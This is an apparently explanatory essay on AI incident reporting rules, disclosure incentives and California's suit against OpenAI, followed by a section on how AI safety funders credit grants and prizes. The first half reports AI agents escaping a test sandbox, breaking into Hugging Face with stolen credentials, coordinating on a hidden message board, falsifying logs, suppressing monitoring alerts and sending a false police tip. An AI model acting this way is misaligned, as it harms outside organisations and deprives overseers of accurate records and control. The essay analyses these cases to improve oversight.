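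### What anonymity costs

The recipient of a confidential report knows who sent it but doesn't tell outsiders, whereas not even the recipient knows who sent an anonymous one. Reports to NASA's system start out confidential and become anonymous only after the analysts have asked their questions.

That order matters a lot for AI. Suppose an anonymous report describes an agent switching off its monitor. An investigator would want to know whether someone had told the agent to save computing power, whether it had done this before and whether the logs still exist. If the report leaves this out, the investigator can't contact the reporter to ask.

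Anonymous reports also make duplicates hard to find. If a laboratory's AI agent breaks into a company's systems through a cloud provider, all three organizations might report it. Without names or exact dates, their reports could look like three separate break-ins. But an analyst who merges similar reports too readily would treat separate incidents as one and miss a fault that has affected several laboratories.

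An open, anonymous channel for AI incidents would also have to deal with false reports from mistaken people, malicious rivals and possibly AI agents. Hoefer recounts that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026.

A regulator cannot use anonymous reports to compare companies. Sixty reports could all come from one laboratory, which would suggest a problem with its safeguards, or six could come from each of ten, which would suggest a problem with the whole industry. Named reports also need some measure of use, such as hours of agent activity. A laboratory with 80 incidents in 4 million hours has 20 per million hours, while one with 10 incidents in 200,000 hours has 50 per million. The second laboratory might still be safer if it looked harder for incidents.

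A neutral body could give each laboratory a permanent code name and keep the key to itself. Analysts could then ask questions through it, match duplicate reports and follow each laboratory over time. With so few laboratories, outsiders would probably guess some of the names, so the raw reports would need to remain confidential. The public could still read about faults that had appeared at several laboratories.

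### Credit for finding someone else's flaw

Software security avoids much of this problem by rewarding people who report other companies' failures. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a repair, often 90 days, before publishing the finding. The maker commonly thanks the researcher by name. Many flaws also receive a permanent number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which Pustozerova and colleagues describe as a way to standardise tracking.

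The flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let a malicious email extract private data went through much the same process. The researchers at Aim Labs who found it could publish under their own names and list the discovery on their CVs, while Microsoft bore most of the embarrassment. In the inequality, the finder receives r and someone else bears most of L, so named reports become attractive again. The prospect of publication also gives the maker a reason to repair the flaw.

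The finder's L may not be zero, since companies can threaten to sue people who test their products without permission. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends safe harbours for outside evaluators. These are politically easier to grant than immunity for developers, because they protect people who look for a fault without excusing whoever created it.

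Crediting people who find flaws works best when outsiders can access the system. They can test a public chatbot for hidden weaknesses, but not a model that a laboratory is still training. Developers can often fix ordinary software by changing a few lines of code, whereas a laboratory may need months to change a model's tendency to deceive its monitors. A fixed 90-day disclosure deadline could therefore publicise an attack method that still works.

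### What the current rules require

Governments mostly rely on the developer to report incidents inside a laboratory. Their rules differ on what counts as an incident and who reads the report.

| Rule or proposal | What calls for a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Certain deaths, injuries and catastrophic harms, or deception of the developer that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State officials, or another suitable authority in an emergency |
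| EU AI Act and code of practice, for the most advanced general-purpose models | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days for a first report under the code, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office |
| US federal guidance of October 2026 | Significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's controls, and near misses | Voluntary | Three federal agencies |
| Singapore's proposed pilot | Categories that participants have yet to agree | Not set | Participating countries and organisations |
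| OpenAI's own policy | Misbehaviour that OpenAI considers ready to disclose | 6 business days, or 12 if a case needs closer review | The public |

SB 53 has the narrowest trigger. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The report can be short, giving the date, a plain description, the reason the event qualifies and whether the model was in internal use. The public can't obtain it through a records request, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the state can share it with the governor, lawmakers, the federal government and other agencies. The attorney general is one of the officials who may pass reports on, so a developer has to assume a confidential report could reach the state's lawyers.

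In the EU, the AI Act imposes the duty on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice gives the deadlines, such as five days for a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. Developers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, have a separate reporting duty under Article 73. Pustozerova and colleagues note that this duty applies from August 2026, although recent amendments postponed the main requirements for such systems to December 2027 or August 2028. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the two kinds of report go to different authorities, and that no rule requires anyone to combine or publish them.

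The US guidance comes from NIST, the federal standards institute, with the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. Hoefer explains that a "control incident" under the guidance doesn't have to harm anyone outside the company, but that it can't be caused primarily by an attacker's hidden instructions. If an agent leaks a file because it followed instructions hidden in a malicious web page, that is a more familiar kind of security failure.

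One episode can therefore fall into three categories. When Anthropic's model submitted real visa applications by mistake, it probably caused a control incident under the federal guidance. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents by their effects, so the episode would probably count as a near miss under that definition because the government processed none of the applications. The episode falls far short of SB 53's threshold. Anyone who pooled reports from all three systems would first have to reconcile these definitions.

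Singapore's plan starts with that problem. Wong suggested that a small group of countries agree on common categories before deciding how to exchange the information securely. He also wants governments and businesses that use AI to contribute, which would make the pool less dependent on what developers choose to report.

OpenAI's deadlines are shorter than most, but they start only when the company decides a case is ready. Cases involving third parties go through a slower review, and legal or security concerns can delay the details further. The company says it may publish a preliminary notice while it investigates. Its policy should help with small failures inside the laboratory, but a report of another break-in at an outside company could still take longer to appear.

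A deadline that runs from discovery also does little when discovery is slow. Anthropic didn't detect the false tip to the Philadelphia police until late September, about two months after its model sent it, and told the police in early October. A rule that allowed 15 days from discovery would not have prevented most of the delay.

### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach tested several of these arrangements. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in a service that fetched software for the test environment and used the flaw to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and broke in with the help of stolen credentials.

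Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself. On 16 July it published an account describing more than 17,000 automated actions, but it didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI identified them as its own on 21 July. Hugging Face could therefore disclose first, and it had much less to lose by disclosing than OpenAI did.

OpenAI then investigated the breach and gave METR and Redwood Research access for a separate inquiry. According to Mission Local, the outside researchers reported that about 1,200 agents had found a secret message board and 700 had joined the attack. Agents had also faked parts of their activity logs. The researchers could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well the company investigated and fixed the problem.

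Hugging Face could therefore describe the attack on its servers, and METR and Redwood could explain how the agents had coordinated. Nobody published an independent account of what OpenAI's managers knew in May. That gap matters to other laboratories because the remedy depends on whether there was no warning or staff misunderstood or ignored one.

California's reporting duty didn't cover the breach. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told lawmakers in August that it "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53. No one had died or been injured, and the damage fell far short of the law's definition of catastrophic harm.

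The deception clause is less clear-cut. It excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, although KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, and the agents had falsified logs. The state could still reasonably conclude that this did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The answer depends on wording that no court has yet interpreted.

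Late changes to the bill made this outcome more likely. According to the Assembly's analysis, they narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that an earlier bill of his, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. OpenAI, which had opposed the earlier bill, has since called for strengthening SB 53.

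OpenAI notified the EU, but GovAI points out that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers share the lessons with the industry. The federal guidance came three months after the breach. Under its definitions, OpenAI would have had a control incident and Hugging Face a cybersecurity incident, so one event could properly have led to two reports.

Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations. OpenAI's admission may have made this easier, since a company loses less by admitting a failure its rivals share, but it also gave every laboratory a reason to search its old logs. The order of the disclosures alone can't show whether the other companies had become more candid or had found more incidents.

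### California's suit against OpenAI

State authorities began questioning OpenAI soon after it came forward. Pennsylvania joined a group of 15 states demanding greater transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama issued a subpoena in August. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued his own in October and sued OpenAI on 16 November.

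The suit claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that it broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safety. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported an allegation that the company missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping while assuring people that it strictly controlled its tests. The suit does not accuse OpenAI of reporting the breach late.

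Much of the evidence came from OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the company had told Bonta's office it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also cites the company's published admission that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

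OpenAI objects that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. A rival's lawyer could easily conclude that a company that counts 80 incidents gives the state more to publicize than one that never counts them. The suit would then raise L for candid companies.

But the suit could also increase the expected loss from staying silent. The inequality above ignores the chance that someone else will reveal the incident. If that happens with probability d and the laboratory then loses M, the expected loss from staying silent is dM. In the earlier example, the named report leaves the laboratory 3.5 worse off after preparation costs. If M = 10, the laboratory should still report when d is above 35%.

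Hugging Face had already published its account when OpenAI came forward, so d was high. But d may be close to zero when an agent escapes one internal machine and reaches another. The same lawsuit could therefore encourage companies to admit attacks on outsiders but discourage them from disclosing failures that only their own staff can see.

The state's allegations are mainly about conduct and false reassurance, which it could have pursued even if OpenAI had said less. It also isn't clear that the company volunteered the figure of 80, since the attorney general was already investigating. If the state can subpoena such figures, a company gets more protection from searching less thoroughly than from keeping quiet, because it can't hand over a count of incidents it never detected. The greater danger may therefore be that laboratories weaken their monitoring, which would be worse than withholding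 reports.

The financial penalty might be small or large. California seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court treated the 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named OpenAI organisations, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could count violations differently, for example by counting misleading statements. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from any misconduct and change how it tests its models, and either could cost far more.

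No court has ruled on the allegations, and it is too early to tell whether laboratories have started to report less. So far, the suit looks more like an attempt to punish unsafe testing and misleading assurances than to punish disclosure. That difference may not reassure other companies if a complaint against them could open with their own incident counts. A court could make the difference clearer by reducing penalties for incidents a company promptly reported and increasing them for those it hid.

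### Near misses and safe harbours

GovAI's September 2026 brief recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, and having independent investigators examine the most serious cases. Developers would have to plan fixes, regulators would check that they made them, and other companies would learn the lessons. These proposals directly address the Hugging Face case, where California's rule didn't apply and OpenAI set the limits of the outside inquiry.

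Near misses are valuable because they are more common than disasters and often share the same causes. United's crew discovered the danger near Washington six weeks before anyone died. An agent that finds a way out of its test environment but stops there can reveal the same weakness as one that goes on to attack a company.

The Frontier Model Forum wants such reports to stay voluntary so that minor anomalies don't distract from serious cases, but volume alone shouldn't decide whether reporting is voluntary. If laboratories sent in 10,000 near misses a year and each took an hour to screen, six full-time analysts could read them all. NASA handles about ten times as many aviation reports each year.

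Defining a near miss is harder. The test in the federal guidance is whether an event created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. One laboratory might report every blocked attempt to open a forbidden website, while another might report only cases where an agent reached the internet. A legal duty to report near misses could also penalise good monitoring, since a laboratory that detects more of them would have to report more and might look more dangerous.

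Airlines must report accidents and some serious incidents, while individuals are invited to report lesser events voluntarily. For AI, a narrow reporting duty could cover any agent that leaves its authorised environment, even if it harms nobody, and a protected voluntary channel could take other reports. Laboratories could then debate what counts as suspicious behaviour without delaying reports of actual escapes.

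A duty to report also needs a penalty large enough to matter. SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The bill's maximum was $10 million before late amendments. Suppose a laboratory expects a report to cost it $5 million in lawsuits and lost business, and sees a 30% chance of being caught if it stays silent. The expected penalty is $300,000 under the present maximum and would have been $3 million under the original one. Neither penalty alone would outweigh the $5 million, although a company caught hiding an incident would probably face other losses.

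Safe harbours instead reduce L. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from legal liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join a voluntary scheme and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith. They would then risk losing the deposit if they left out embarrassing cases.

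The main objection is that immunity might excuse the careless behaviour that reporting is supposed to prevent. A laboratory could skip an expensive safeguard, report the resulting attack within a day and claim protection. If the immunity covered private lawsuits, a company such as Hugging Face could lose its right to compensation because the laboratory responsible had reported the attack.

A narrower safe harbour could bar the state from using the report itself as evidence but let it prove the same facts from logs or witnesses. It could exclude harm to outsiders, deliberate violations and false or incomplete reports, much as aviation excludes accidents and crimes. Under this rule, OpenAI would still have had to answer for the attack on Hugging Face, but it could have reported an agent that escaped and harmed nobody without the state being able to use the report against it.

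The promise would also have to bind the officials whom laboratories fear. A federal agency's promise not to penalise candid reports wouldn't by itself stop California from suing over them. The FAA's promise is valuable to pilots because the FAA is the body that can suspend their licences. AI laboratories face state attorneys general, foreign regulators and private plaintiffs, so a safe harbour from any one of them would leave much of L in place. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours first, which would let regulators find out whether limited protection brings in reports they would not otherwise receive.

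## How funders judge what their money achieved

A foundation that pays for a detector of unsafe agent behaviour can easily find out whether the team built it, but will have a much harder time finding out whether the team would have built it without the grant. Another foundation or the professor's own department might have paid the salaries. In that case, the grant would have changed little, and the foundation could have backed a project that had no other source of money.

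Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given contributor. The philosopher William MacAskill recommended this measure in his book *Doing Good Better*. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* opens with his reason, that what matters is whether good is done, not who does it. The measure makes sense for one funder choosing between grants, but it causes problems when several contributors to the same project each publish their own figure.

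### Three claims on one detector

Suppose the foundation and the university team can together produce a detector worth 60 units to the field, or 90 if a compute provider also lends GPUs. Every other combination produces nothing, because the team can't work without salaries, and the foundation and compute provider can't build a detector without the team.

The detector, worth 90, would not exist without both the foundation and the team, so each has a counterfactual impact of 90. Without the GPUs it would still be worth 60, so the compute provider's impact is 30. Each figure is correct, but together they add up to 210. A government that added up such claims to learn what AI safety spending had achieved would more than double the true figure.

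The Shapley value avoids this double counting. It averages what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could have joined:

| Order of joining | Foundation adds | Team adds | Compute provider adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation, team, compute | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Foundation, compute, team | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Team, foundation, compute | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Team, compute, foundation | 90 | 0 | 0 |
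| Compute, foundation, team | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Compute, team, foundation | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 40 | 40 | 10 |

The averages add up to 90. The compute provider gets only 10 because its GPUs add nothing unless it joins last, which happens in two of the six orders.

Counterfactual figures can also be too small. Suppose a team needs funding from one of two equally willing foundations to build a detector, which is worth 90 whichever one pays. If either foundation disappeared, the other would pay, so each has a counterfactual impact of 0, while the team's is 90. Anyone reading the foundations' figures would wrongly conclude that philanthropy had contributed nothing to the project.

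Under Shapley accounting, a foundation adds 90 only when it arrives after the team and before the other foundation. This happens in one of the six possible orders, so each foundation gets 15 and the team gets 60. The team's share grows as each funder becomes easier to replace. With seven willing foundations, the team would get 78.75 and each foundation about 1.6.

### Past credit and the next grant

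Sempere (2019) argued for this method in *Shapley values*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about finding the most effective ways to do good. Shapley values always add up to the total value produced, and contributors who make the same difference get equal shares. Someone who never adds anything gets nothing, and nobody can gain credit by joining earlier or later.

In Sempere's first example, two donors have $1,000 each. Project P needs both donations and is worth 15, while projects Q and R need one donation each and are worth 10 each. Each donor can claim a counterfactual impact of 15 if both fund P, but only 10 if they fund Q and R. Donors who want the largest claim will choose P, which produces a total value of 15 instead of 20. Shapley accounting gives each donor 7.5 for P and 10 for Q or R, so donors get more credit for the better outcome.

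This is a good argument against rewarding funders for their counterfactual claims. It is less convincing as advice to funders who only want good results, because two such donors could talk, compare 15 with 20, and choose Q and R without dividing any credit.

Shapley values can also lead a funder to the wrong grant. Suppose the first foundation has already signed the agreement for the detector. The second can join it, which would change nothing, or fund a small study worth 20 that needs both the foundation's money and one researcher. Calculated mechanically, the second foundation's Shapley value is 15 for joining the detector project and 10 for funding the study. But joining the detector project leaves the total value at 90, while funding the study raises it to 110. A funder should therefore choose its next grant by its marginal effect, meaning what the grant would add to what others have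 already decided to do.

Supporters of Shapley accounting can answer that the calculation should take the signed agreement as given. The second foundation's share for joining then falls to 0, and the two methods agree. Supporters also point out that few decisions are settled, because funders meet year after year and adjust to each other. If the second foundation always waits to see what the first will fund, the first has a reason to wait too. Each might then turn down the detector team because it expects the other to pay, and nobody would fund a project worth 90.

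The marginal effect seems the better guide for choosing the next grant, provided that funders tell each other their plans. Shapley values are more useful afterwards, when funders want to report their achievements without claiming the same result several times. Even then, the method has some awkward features:

- **It needs many guesses.** Someone has to estimate what each combination of contributors would have produced. Three contributors have seven combinations and ten have 1,023, nearly all of which never happened.
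- **It depends on who counts as one contributor.** If a foundation and a team are both essential to a result worth 60, each gets 30. If the team's three members count separately and all are essential, the foundation's share falls to 15. In an example of Sempere's about vaccination in India, dividing the government into ten agencies cuts a charity's share from 250,000 people to about 45,000, although the charity did exactly the same work.
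- **It can reward a funder for not paying.** Sempere imagines a charity that spends $1 million on bed nets when a government department would otherwise have spent $500,000 on them. The department spends nothing but gets $250,000 of the credit.

Sharing credit this way also makes a funder look worse than rivals that don't. If four organisations each spend $5,000 on a result that needs all of them, each can truthfully claim to have secured it for $5,000. Under Shapley accounting, each would report the full cost of $20,000. A funder that switches on its own will therefore seem a quarter as efficient as the other three. To avoid this, funders would have to switch together, or donors would have to insist that they all do.

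Sempere applies the same reasoning to blame. If ten people each release a dangerous AI model and the first release does all the damage, none of them has any counterfactual impact, because another would have caused the same damage anyway. The Shapley value assigns each person a tenth of the damage, which matches most people's sense of responsibility better than assigning them none.

### What each party wants to count

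Researchers, laboratories and funders can agree that a project succeeded and still want to report it differently.

| | What they want counted | Over what period | What they would rather not report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Papers, citations and named roles | Until the next job or grant application | Failed experiments, and how much a collaborator or another grant contributed |
| Laboratories | Findings that make a product safer or show that the company is careful | Until the next model or product launch | Flaws they haven't fixed, and safeguards they rejected as too expensive |
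| Funders | Safety work that would not otherwise have existed | Several years, since a result may take that long to prove useful | Grants that changed nothing, and other funders that were ready to pay |

Much of this follows from how researchers get jobs and why companies publish, but it also makes it harder for a funder to compare its own grantees. Suppose two teams build a benchmark together that is worth 60 units, and each produces a separate result worth 20. Their funder can renew only one grant. If both teams report half of the benchmark, each has a record of 50. If only one claims the whole benchmark, its record rises to 80 and it wins the renewal. If both do so, neither has an advantage, and the funder records 160 units for work worth 100.

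The funder can discourage this by reading the two reports side by side and asking each team to describe the other's part. That doesn't work when the teams have different funders who never compare reports. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which leads a large grant programme, the Alignment Project, requires applicants to declare money from other sources, so a reviewer at least knows whose annual report might contain the same paper.

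Funders are tempted to choose projects that hardly need their money. A well-known university laboratory might have a 90% chance of finishing a project without a grant and a 95% chance with one. For an obscure group, the chances might be 5% and 40%. If both projects are worth 100 when finished, the grant adds an expected 5 in the first case and 35 in the second. But a funder that reports the success rate of its grants would choose the laboratory, because 95% is higher than 40%.

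*The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) measured the effect of medical research grants by comparing applicants to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) who scored just above and just below the funding line. A standard grant, worth roughly $1.7 million, led to only about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. Jacob and Lefgren suggest this is probably because many unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere. Counting everything the successful applicants published would have made the grants look far more productive.

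AI safety researchers probably have fewer other sources of funding than medical scientists, so a grant may matter more to them. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is far larger than most others in the field. Its technical AI safety team alone made over $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Researchers it turns down may have no other funder to ask for a similar sum.

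Figures about people's careers raise the same difficulty. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that over 80% of alumni of one training programme, which accepts 4–7% of applicants, now work full-time in AI safety and security. But a programme this selective may choose people who were already heading for such jobs. If 60% of alumni would have got there anyway (an invented figure), the programme changed the careers of about 20%.

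The Alignment Project could estimate the effect of its grants better than most funders can. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 teams applied, 101 were shortlisted and 60 received grants. The 41 shortlisted teams that narrowly missed out had also worked with the institute to improve their proposals, so they are a reasonable comparison group. If UK AISI asked them two years later what they had done instead, it could learn how many projects went ahead without its money. The groups would be small, and because the reviewers presumably chose the better proposals, the comparison would work best for teams with similar scores.

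### How grant terms change the research

A funder affects a project through its conditions as well as its money. Suppose a team can use a familiar method that produces 10 units of useful work a year, or try a new one that produces nothing in its first year. The new method has a 50% chance of then producing 40 a year. If it fails, the team can go back to the familiar one. Over three years, the familiar method produces 30 and the new one is expected to produce

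0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50

But if the funder drops any team that has nothing to show after one year, the new method produces 0, and a sensible team won't try it.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) looked for this effect in the life sciences by comparing two groups of accomplished researchers. One group had appointments from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), which tolerates early failure and lets people change direction. The other relied on NIH grants with short review cycles, deliverables fixed in advance and renewal rules that were hard on failure.

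HHMI picks scientists it expects to do well, so simply comparing them with NIH-funded scientists would be unfair. Azoulay and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the NIH-funded scientists who most resembled the HHMI scientists before HHMI appointed them, and compared how each group's work changed afterwards. They estimated that HHMI's support raised a scientist's total output by 39% and the number of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. The HHMI scientists also moved into new lines of research and published more papers that did worse than anything they had written before.

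The extra flops make the result more believable, because people who take more risks should fail more often. It is still hard to say which of HHMI's terms made the difference. An HHMI appointment also brings money and prestige, and the weighting can't correct for talent that a publication record doesn't show. The study is good evidence for the whole package, but not that a funder could get the same benefit just by extending a two-year grant to five years.

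The Alignment Project's terms are closer to the NIH's. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), projects that the institute funds directly should last four to six months, and others six to 24 months, though neither range is strict. A grant can pay a doctoral student, but not for a full four-year degree. If a team can't complete its project, the funders review the project and may stop the funding or ask for some of it back, unless the team has valid reasons.

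Short grants may do less harm in AI safety than in biology. A team can run many experiments on language models in a month, and a five-year plan would probably involve models that nobody will be using by the end. But some questions, such as whether a theory of how models form goals is correct, may take years to answer. One inexpensive improvement would be to define milestones as experiments to finish rather than results to achieve. A team that showed that a promising method doesn't work would then have met its target.

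### What AI safety funders ask for and publish

Coefficient Giving doesn't require formal written reports by default, according to its *Grantmaking Process*. The staff member who investigated the grant usually checks in about every six months, by phone or form, to ask about progress and difficulties. Smaller grants may have no check-ins. When a grant is due for renewal, staff investigate again, focusing on what has happened since the last grant.

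Some grantees still have to write reports, usually for legal reasons. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* gives the example of the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which holds some of the money and may need reports to comply with regulations. Coefficient Giving usually doesn't see these reports and advises grantees to spend as little time on them as possible. It also leaves acknowledgements up to authors, and tells them it doesn't "want or need any special attention or recognition".

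This is generous to researchers, and a private phone call is probably a better place than a public report to admit that an experiment failed. But nobody outside the call learns of the failure, so another team may repeat it. Optional acknowledgements also make it harder to trace papers back to their grants. Because one funder is so large in this field, readers would also benefit from knowing whether a paper's authors, critics and reviewers all depend on the same funder.

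Coefficient Giving usually adds its grants to a public database within a few months, according to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, with rare exceptions, such as when publicity could put a grantee at risk. From 2012 to mid-2025 it also wrote a short page on most grants. EA Funds, which makes smaller grants, used to explain its reasoning in public reports. *EA Funds has a public grants database* praises those reports but notes that they took a lot of time to write. Such databases help other funders avoid paying for the same project twice, but they contain little information about whether the projects worked.

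The Alignment Project asks for much more. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the programme pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones. Grantees also typically have a monthly call with a researcher from the programme. At the end they submit a report, and staff check whether the team has met every agreed outcome. These checks protect public money, but payment in arrears is difficult for a small nonprofit that has to pay salaries first. In exceptional cases, the programme can make one payment in advance.

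Double counting is also easy when a programme has many backers. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists 16 funders, including governments, charities and AI companies. If each told its own donors or shareholders that it had supported 60 projects, their claims would add up to 960 projects. They could instead divide the projects in proportion to what each funder paid. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million available, about a fifth, so it would claim around 12 projects. This is simpler than calculating Shapley values, but it gives no credit to whoever organised the programme and persuaded the others to join.

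Sempere also works through a case where one donor attracts another. Because a charity commits $1 million, a foundation adds $400,000 that it would otherwise have spent on something half as useful. The charity can claim a counterfactual impact worth $1.2 million and the foundation $400,000, which together is $200,000 more than they spent. Their Shapley values are $1.1 million and $300,000. The charity still gets some credit for attracting the money, but the foundation keeps most of the credit for its own donation.

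When UK AISI announced the 60 grants, it expected to open another round in the summer. It now says on its website that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it plans other academic grants. A team that accepted a short grant hoping to renew it may now need a new funder. If so, it will need results that someone unfamiliar with its work can judge quickly, which will usually mean papers.

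Few funders go back to their grantees years later and publish what they find, but *Astral Codex Ten*, a blog with a grants programme in many fields, has done so. *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* contains progress reports in the grantees' own words, with the funder's comments. Many grantees didn't reply, in some cases because the request went to their spam folders. People whose projects failed may also be less keen to answer, so the updates probably make the programme look more successful than it was. But the blog lists the grantees who didn't reply, so readers can make some allowance for them.

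A stricter funder could have researchers register their planned tests before they start, so that readers can ask about any test whose results never appear. Arnold Ventures' *Open Science Guidelines for Research Grants* asks researchers to register a detailed plan in advance and to make their data, code and articles open. AI safety funders would need exceptions for confidential logs and dangerous attack methods, but these exceptions are a poor reason to keep the list of planned tests private.

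### When a laboratory pays

A charity that funds a test of an AI model can be pleased with the grant even if the model does badly. For the company that makes the model, the same result may mean bad publicity and an expensive repair.

Medicine has the best evidence on whether such conflicts affect results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined many comparisons of drug and medical device studies. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were about 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Standard checks of the studies' methods didn't explain the difference. Companies may have sponsored trials of better products, but they can also choose a weak competitor for comparison or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. A laboratory that pays for tests of its own models could do much the same.

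Nobody has made a similar comparison for AI safety grants, and laboratories often pay through a pool, as OpenAI did with the Alignment Project, instead of hiring a researcher directly. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* presents the company's $7.5 million grant as support for ideas that researchers can pursue outside frontier laboratories. UK AISI runs the programme and a panel assesses the proposals, which is much safer than letting a company choose who will examine its products.

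The separation isn't complete, however, because each funder in the coalition may also score applications by its own criteria. The institute says limits on publication will vary with the project and its funding source. Applicants would be wise to ask which of the 16 funders is paying them, and whether that funder can delay or block a paper, before they agree to study one of its models.

The AI Safety Fund has closer ties to AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in late 2023 with several philanthropists and more than $10 million. The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, managed it at first, but the companies' own Frontier Model Forum took over when Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, selected from over 100 proposals. It gives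 the title of each project but doesn't explain what the grantees have to report or who can see their results before publication.

The grants include work on monitors to catch AI agents scheming against their developers and on tests of whether agents could help someone cause mass harm. Laboratories can use both, so their interests and the public's overlap a good deal. These interests would be more likely to conflict over a project that showed that one member's safeguards were much worse than another's. The Forum could reassure outsiders by publishing its grant terms and promising that no member can veto a paper.

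### Prizes and payment after results

A funder that pays only for finished work doesn't have to predict who will succeed. With a prize, the funder announces the reward in advance. With retroactive funding, the funder pays for work that has already proved useful, sometimes without having set a task. Both move the risk from the funder to the researcher, who has to cover the costs until the money arrives.

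Suppose a project would cost a fellow $40,000 in living expenses and has a 50% chance of success. A funder has promised $100,000 for a successful result, so the expected payment is $50,000. The fellow needs money during the project, so an investor could provide the $40,000 now in return for the reward. But if the investor thinks there is only a 70% chance that the funder will keep its promise, the expected payment falls to $35,000, which is less than the investment. Retroactive funding therefore depends heavily on the funder's reputation for paying.

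A retroactive payment is worth making because it makes the funder's next promise believable. It can't affect whether the work it pays for happens, since that work is already complete. But if funders withheld payment for that reason, nobody would trust them and the next project wouldn't start. The argument for giving credit regardless of who acts first is strongest in this case.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, offered prizes for ways to get an AI model to reveal what it knows. It received 197 proposals and paid $274,000 for 56 of them, in awards of $1,000 to $20,000. The proposals came in quickly, but none solved the problem. If the center had offered a prize only for a full solution, it would have paid nothing but might have attracted far fewer people.

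The Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The judges awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 each and no first or second prizes. *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (Wei et al.) then tested larger models and found that only four of the 11 tasks still showed the pattern. A funder that waited a year or two before paying could have rewarded the findings that lasted, but entrants would have waited longer for their money.

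Neither contest had a comparison group, so they can't show how much of the work would have happened without a prize. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012) comes closer, with a study of a century of farm machinery competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England ran from 1839. The society rotated some of its prize categories on a fixed schedule, so those categories didn't simply follow what inventors were already working on. Prizes attracted more entrants and better patents, and medals had a stronger effect than money. The medals presumably helped sell machines, much as a safety award might help a researcher get a job.

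Larger promises of payment have worked when funders could define success precisely. In 2009 governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to subsidise a pneumococcal vaccine for poor countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) found in *Advance Market Commitments* that the vaccine spread about five years faster than a rotavirus vaccine without such a commitment. The comparison covers only two vaccines. Versions of the pneumococcal vaccine were already close to market, so the money mainly encouraged companies to build factories rather than invent a vaccine.

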